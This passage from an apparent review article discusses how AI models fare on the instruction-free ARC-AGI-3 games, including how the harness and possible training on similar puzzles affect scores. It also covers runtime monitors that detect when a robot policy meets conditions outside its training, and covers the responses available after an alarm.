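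### Games without instructions

Large language models provide a less controlled test, but their training is far more varied. They have learned from enormous amounts of text, including much about games and puzzles. If broad experience teaches a general way of finding out rules, it is likely to appear in these models.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the objects do and what the goal is. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, the games avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on basic notions that people share. *Schema* (2026) describes screens of 64 × 64 cells and three groups of games: 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 for the organizers' own tests, and 55 for a competition. Later levels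 recombine what the player has learned, and *VISTA* (2026) notes that they also add new objects and constraints.

People who had never seen the games solved all of them. The score compares a model with such first-time players. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each completed level earns

(human actions / model actions)²,

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten players. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25 percent for that level. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. At launch a level could earn at most 100 percent, while *VISTA* gives a limit of 115 percent. A low score can therefore mean that a model never worked out the rules, or that it worked them out slowly.

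At launch the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent. This is weaker evidence that models can't cope with new rules than it first seemed, because part of the difficulty may lie in reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as closely as possible with short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The copies were not exact, because some of the puzzles are spatial, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few actions. Still, the result suggests that models of that generation could discover many of the rules when the games were presented as text.

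Official scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in another setup on September 3.

#### The effect of the harness

The two figures for Astra differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra with both, at several settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

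| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

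OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent when it kept its reasoning between steps and summarized old material, against 7.8 percent in the official test. The first score is nearly five times the second, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same games.

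This fits what happened to the cube-turning robot hand when researchers wiped its memory. A player that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the rules again from its notes. Much of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent therefore probably reflects how well Astra retained what it had discovered, rather than whether it could discover it.

A harness can also contain knowledge of a particular game, which would make a high score meaningless as a test of new rules. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out such setups but accepts general settings that any customer can use and nobody developed for the benchmark. He grants that companies are compared less evenly when each uses its own settings.

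#### What the scores show about new rules

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. WorldCloner also keeps explicit rules, but its designers built it to do so. Astra also needed no retraining, whereas PPO took 2.25 million steps to learn that a different key opened a door. Astra's results are the best evidence so far that a system with broad enough training can work out unfamiliar rules while it plays.

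The ARC-AGI-3 results are much weaker evidence about which training produced the ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in Opus 5's score and developed the model after the test's format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on many similar puzzles without using the actual test games. In that case the score would be a success for training over rule variants, but only within one style of game. If Anthropic didn't do this, the score would point to a more general skill. Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it.

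Results on Witness, a private benchmark that Guanghan Ning built from interactive puzzle games, offer limited evidence on this question. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognized them instead of discovering them. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on puzzles of a certain genre.

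Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games but scored far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, though much smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. Detailed results on many games with unfamiliar combinations of rules, rather than on a single game, could settle the disagreement.

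Broad experience can also mislead a model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models commonly failed by mistaking a new game for one they knew from training. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a model's expectations from video games help when they match the new game, but when they don't, each action reinforces the wrong reading. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43 percent, but Astra's results suggest that such errors have become much rarer, at least in these games.

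The games are also easier than house rules in one respect. The player knows from the start that the rules are unknown and so has good reason to experiment, whereas the Monopoly guest believes the rules are familiar. Later levels in ARC-AGI-3 mostly add to what the player has already worked out. A version in which a rule from the second level stopped holding in the fifth, without warning, would be closer to the guest's situation.

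## Checking during use whether conditions still fit the training

A frozen policy produces an action for every observation, even when conditions are outside the range it was trained on. Engineers can add a *monitor*, a program that runs beside the policy and checks whether conditions still resemble the training. If they don't, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot stops, switches to another policy or goes back for more training.

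Sensors can't directly measure whether present conditions fall within the trained range, so monitors have to infer it, for instance from disagreement between several networks or from sensor readings that are unlikely under a model.

### Disagreement among critics

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, introduced UARL (uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning), which decides whether a policy from simulation is ready for the real robot. It trains several *critics*, networks that each estimate the return the policy can expect after taking action a in state s. The measure of disagreement is their variance,

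σ² = (1/N) × Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μ)²,

where N is the number of critics, Qᵢ(s, a) is the estimate of critic i, and μ is the average estimate. Three critics that estimate 48, 50 and 52 have a variance of about 2.7. If they estimate 20, 50 and 80, it is 600.

1. The designers collect simulated runs in a narrow range of variants, and a second set in a slightly wider range. They vary one quantity, such as the robot's mass.
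2. The policy and critics learn from the narrow set in the usual way. An extra term, exp(−error²/2δ²), penalizes each critic for being accurate on the wider set. The error is the gap between a critic's estimate and its *target*, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and δ sets how quickly the penalty fades as the error grows. This deliberately spoils the critics' estimates just outside the range, so that they disagree there.
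3. Somebody records a few real runs with an existing policy that is known to be safe. The critics evaluate these recordings, and if their variance is below a threshold, the new policy may run on the robot. The threshold comes from the variance in familiar runs.
4. If the variance is too high, the designers widen the range. The outer set joins the ordinary training data, a new outer set takes its place, and training continues until the recordings pass.

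The penalty pushes each critic away from its own target, not away from the other critics, so disagreement depends on the critics erring in different directions. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that low variance doesn't prove that conditions are familiar, because critics may agree by coincidence on conditions that were absent from training.

They also claim that any departure from the range must change the correct estimates by at least a proportional amount, so that the variance will reliably reveal it. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it uses an upper limit on how much a change can matter where it needs a lower limit. Some changes don't affect the return at all. The critics also receive only the state and the action, so a change has to show up in these before it can affect the variance. On the thin ice from the floor example, these inputs would also be normal during the first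 slow step.

### Tests of UARL

Danesh and colleagues tested UARL on five simulated robots, varying mass, friction or the randomness of the starting position one at a time. For a four-legged robot, they widened the range of masses from the default to five and then ten times as much. At each stage, UARL's critics separated familiar from unfamiliar masses more clearly than those of five other methods. The paper reports these results as plots of the variance and gives no rates of missed or false alarms.

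As the training range widened toward the test conditions, the variance fell and the policy's return under those conditions rose. A check before deployment needs lower variance to go with higher return, but three rounds of training on steadily wider ranges would tend to produce that pattern regardless. These rounds don't show that variance can be used to distinguish a good policy from a bad one trained on the same range.

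Another test changed conditions in the middle of an episode. A two-legged runner trained at a friction of 0.5, with an outer set at 0.6, and the friction jumped to 0.8 at a random step between 600 and 800. Only UARL's variance rose clearly above the threshold. Detecting the change didn't help the policy run on the new surface. Its return dropped more than the returns of methods that had trained on data from that surface.

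For a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, the researchers first trained a policy with simulated loads between −1 and +1 kilogram. Its variance on ten recorded runs was too high to pass the check, so they widened the range to ±3 kilograms and trained further, after which all ten runs passed. The robot then walked for 60 seconds on each of three surfaces, and carried a 3-kilogram load, without a failure. They report no hardware trial of the rejected policy, so the result shows that the approved policy worked, but not that the check prevented a failure.

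UARL's computing requirements are fairly modest. In one comparison, it added about 10 percent to the training time and raised memory use from about 2 to 4 gigabytes. But it varies only one quantity at a time, so it can miss difficult combinations.

### Watching every step

In simulation, Danesh and colleagues also used the variance to monitor ANYmal-D continuously, with an alarm threshold based on the level that covers 95 percent of familiar conditions. This threshold could cause frequent false alarms when checked at every step. If 5 percent of familiar steps exceeded it, a robot running 50 control steps per second would average 2.5 false alarms per second.

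*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this kind of continuous use as a complement to domain randomization, for whatever mismatch remains after training. A network learns from simulated runs what a humanoid's sensor readings normally look like under a given policy, then scores how surprising each new reading is during use. The monitor raises an alarm if any one reading's score exceeds its highest score in a calibration run by more than five standard deviations, or if the average over all readings passes a similar limit.

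RAPT's alarm limits were set in simulation so that 0.5 percent of normal episodes caused a false alarm. RAPT then detected between 67 and 75 percent of disturbed episodes, depending on the task, while the strongest alternative detected 30 to 44 percent. On a real humanoid, after three one-minute calibration runs, it detected 89 percent of 63 disturbed runs. The hardware test included only 15 normal runs, and even a monitor with no false alarms in 15 runs could have a true false-alarm rate of nearly one in five. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether alarms would be rare enough for daily work.

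### Learning when to stop

RAPT and UARL set their limits by measurement and can't guarantee what happens before an alarm. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove such a guarantee in *Learning When to Stop* for imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert. The learner receives runs from the training environment that show the expert's states and actions, and runs from a changed environment that show only the states. One of their examples is dashcam footage from a new city, which shows where the drivers went but not how they steered.

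Their method, SeqRejectron, returns a policy and a rule for stopping it.

1. It keeps every candidate policy that matches all of the expert's recorded actions in the training environment, and picks one of them to act.
2. It selects a small group of *validators* from the remaining candidates. It uses the state-only runs to find validators that disagree with the acting policy as early as possible.
3. During use, the acting policy continues as long as every validator would take the same action. It stops at the first disagreement.

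The expert is one of the candidates, so if the validators disagree with the acting policy before any other candidate does, the policy has done what the expert would have done up to that point. A small group of validators is enough. If K validators and one more candidate come from the same random draw, the chance that the extra candidate disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), or 5 percent with 19 validators. A result from game theory extends this to an expert who isn't a random draw, provided that the method draws its validators suitably.

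The guarantee is that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the changed environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same steps. If there are equally many runs of both kinds, both error limits shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Episode length affects these limits only through the largest possible cost and the number of candidates.

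With 1,000 candidates and 95 percent confidence, these limits require about 49,000 runs with actions and 230,000 without to keep the stopping rate below 10 percent and the extra cost below 10 percent of the maximum. Real performance may be much better, because the proof covers the worst case.

The assumptions also restrict its use. The changed environment must have the same states, actions and costs, so the goal can't change. Someone must have observed the expert handling the change before the learner encounters it, which excludes unforeseen changes. The basic proof requires the expert to be among the candidates, although a later version allows some mismatch with weaker limits. The guarantee also allows a policy that stops immediately in the changed environment, unless the two environments are similar enough to limit how often it stops.

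#### Wind on the lunar lander

When the policies choose actions at random, validators may differ slightly at every step without any clear disagreement. The method then adds up the differences and stops when the total exceeds a budget θ. The difference at one step is

d² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) × q(a)),

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. If one policy splits its choice between two actions 90 to 10 and the other splits it evenly, d² is about 0.106, and a budget of 2 runs out after 19 steps.

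Goel, Pei and Wang tried this in Lunar Lander with 30 runs of each kind, repeating the experiment 20 times. The training environment had no wind, while the changed one had wind to the right and a stronger push at the start. After an alarm, the expert took over. With a suitable budget, this happened in almost none of the windless episodes but often in the wind. A larger budget delayed the handovers, and results in the wind worsened toward those of the policy flying alone.

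The proof doesn't cover the simpler method the test used to choose three validators. The test also trained the policy in a single environment, so it doesn't show how the stopping rule would work with domain randomization. Demonstrations from many variants would probably eliminate more candidates and so cause fewer stops.

### How a wider range affects alarms

UARL cleared the alarm on ANYmal-D by widening the randomization range. The ten recordings stayed the same, but the critics had trained on more variants and the threshold had moved. This is the intended effect, since the policy has now trained with heavier and lighter loads. It also means a real change within the wider range may go unnoticed.

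Suppose a robot carries a 5-kilogram parcel, and its scale has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.5 kilograms. A monitor raises an alarm when a reading is outside the trained range. Part of the contents then falls out, leaving 3.5 kilograms.

| Trained range | False alarms per reading, full parcel | Alarms per reading, contents lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 kg | 4.6% | 84% |
| 3 to 7 kg | Less than 0.01% | 16% |

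The wider range nearly eliminates false alarms, but most readings no longer show the loss. The policy may walk well with 3.5 kilograms, but the customer still receives a half-empty package. In other cases the policy itself performs poorly, because training on a variant doesn't guarantee good performance on it.

None of these studies measured missed and false alarms at several range widths against the same set of changes. UARL's tests came closest, but the conditions that counted as unfamiliar changed each time the range widened. Two of the methods compared with UARL separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions less well as the range widened. One of them, EDAC, separated them well after the first widening but rarely after the second. The critics had also trained for longer by then, so the width may not be the cause. A direct test would train monitors on several widths, expose all of them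 to the same changes, and record the policy's return, so that a missed alarm counts for more when the policy fails.

A wider range can also cause more alarms if the monitor predicts failure instead of unfamiliarity. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to predict whether a humanoid could regain its balance from its current position and movement. Its predictions average over simulated variants with different friction, mass and motor settings. One version treats a state as safe if the predicted chance of failure is at most 10 percent.

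A monitor that predicts falls makes the same kind of compromise as a memoryless policy. Suppose a stumble never leads to a fall on firm ground but leads to one 80 percent of the time on ice. If half of the training variants are icy, the monitor predicts a 40 percent chance of a fall after any stumble, and the alarm sounds on both floors. If only one in ten is icy, it predicts 8 percent, and the alarm does not sound even on ice.

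### Stopping, falling back or retraining

Stopping needs no second policy for the task, but a humanoid in the middle of a step can't simply freeze. Munn and colleagues let an alarm trigger a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that learns when the robot can stop safely. Its simulated stops begin from states recorded on the real robot, so simulator errors can only affect the stop itself. Targeted domain randomization covers some of these errors.

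Feng and colleagues switch to a cautious balancing policy instead. They tested this by pushing the pelvis, torso or foot of a simulated humanoid as it walked, with 4,096 trials for each maximum push length.

| Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.63% | 0.44% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 seconds | 5.86% | 4.59% | 13.0% |
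| 0.3 seconds | 12.21% | 8.94% | 20.2% |

The monitor prevented about a quarter of the falls from the longest pushes. It helped a poor walking policy much more. With heavy sensor noise and blackouts, falls without any push dropped from 35 to about 11 percent, but the robot switched to balancing in 93 percent of trials, so it walked little. For the hardest pushes, a confident prediction of a fall came on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground, which may be long enough to soften the fall. The hardware demonstration did not include failure rates.

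Retraining is the only one of these responses that improves the policy for the new conditions, and it takes the longest. The table compares what each response needed in these studies.

| Response | Preparation | Time after the alarm | Data from the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A way to stop safely | As long as the stop takes | Three one-minute runs for RAPT's limits |
| Switch to a balancing policy | The second policy and about 6 hours to train the monitor | Up to 3 seconds to regain balance | None for training |
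| Hand over to an expert | Expert runs in both environments | None, if the expert is ready | 30 runs of each kind in Lunar Lander, which was itself simulated |
| Widen the range and retrain | A simulator that can vary what changed | 1,000 training steps with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel | Ten runs under the new conditions |

An operator can stop the robot at once and retrain it afterwards. But UARL needs ten recordings from a policy that is still safe under the new conditions, and a robot that has just had to stop may not have one. The simulator must also include the quantity that changed. If the variance stays high however far the range grows, Danesh and colleagues advise ending the training and reconsidering the randomization or the recorded data.
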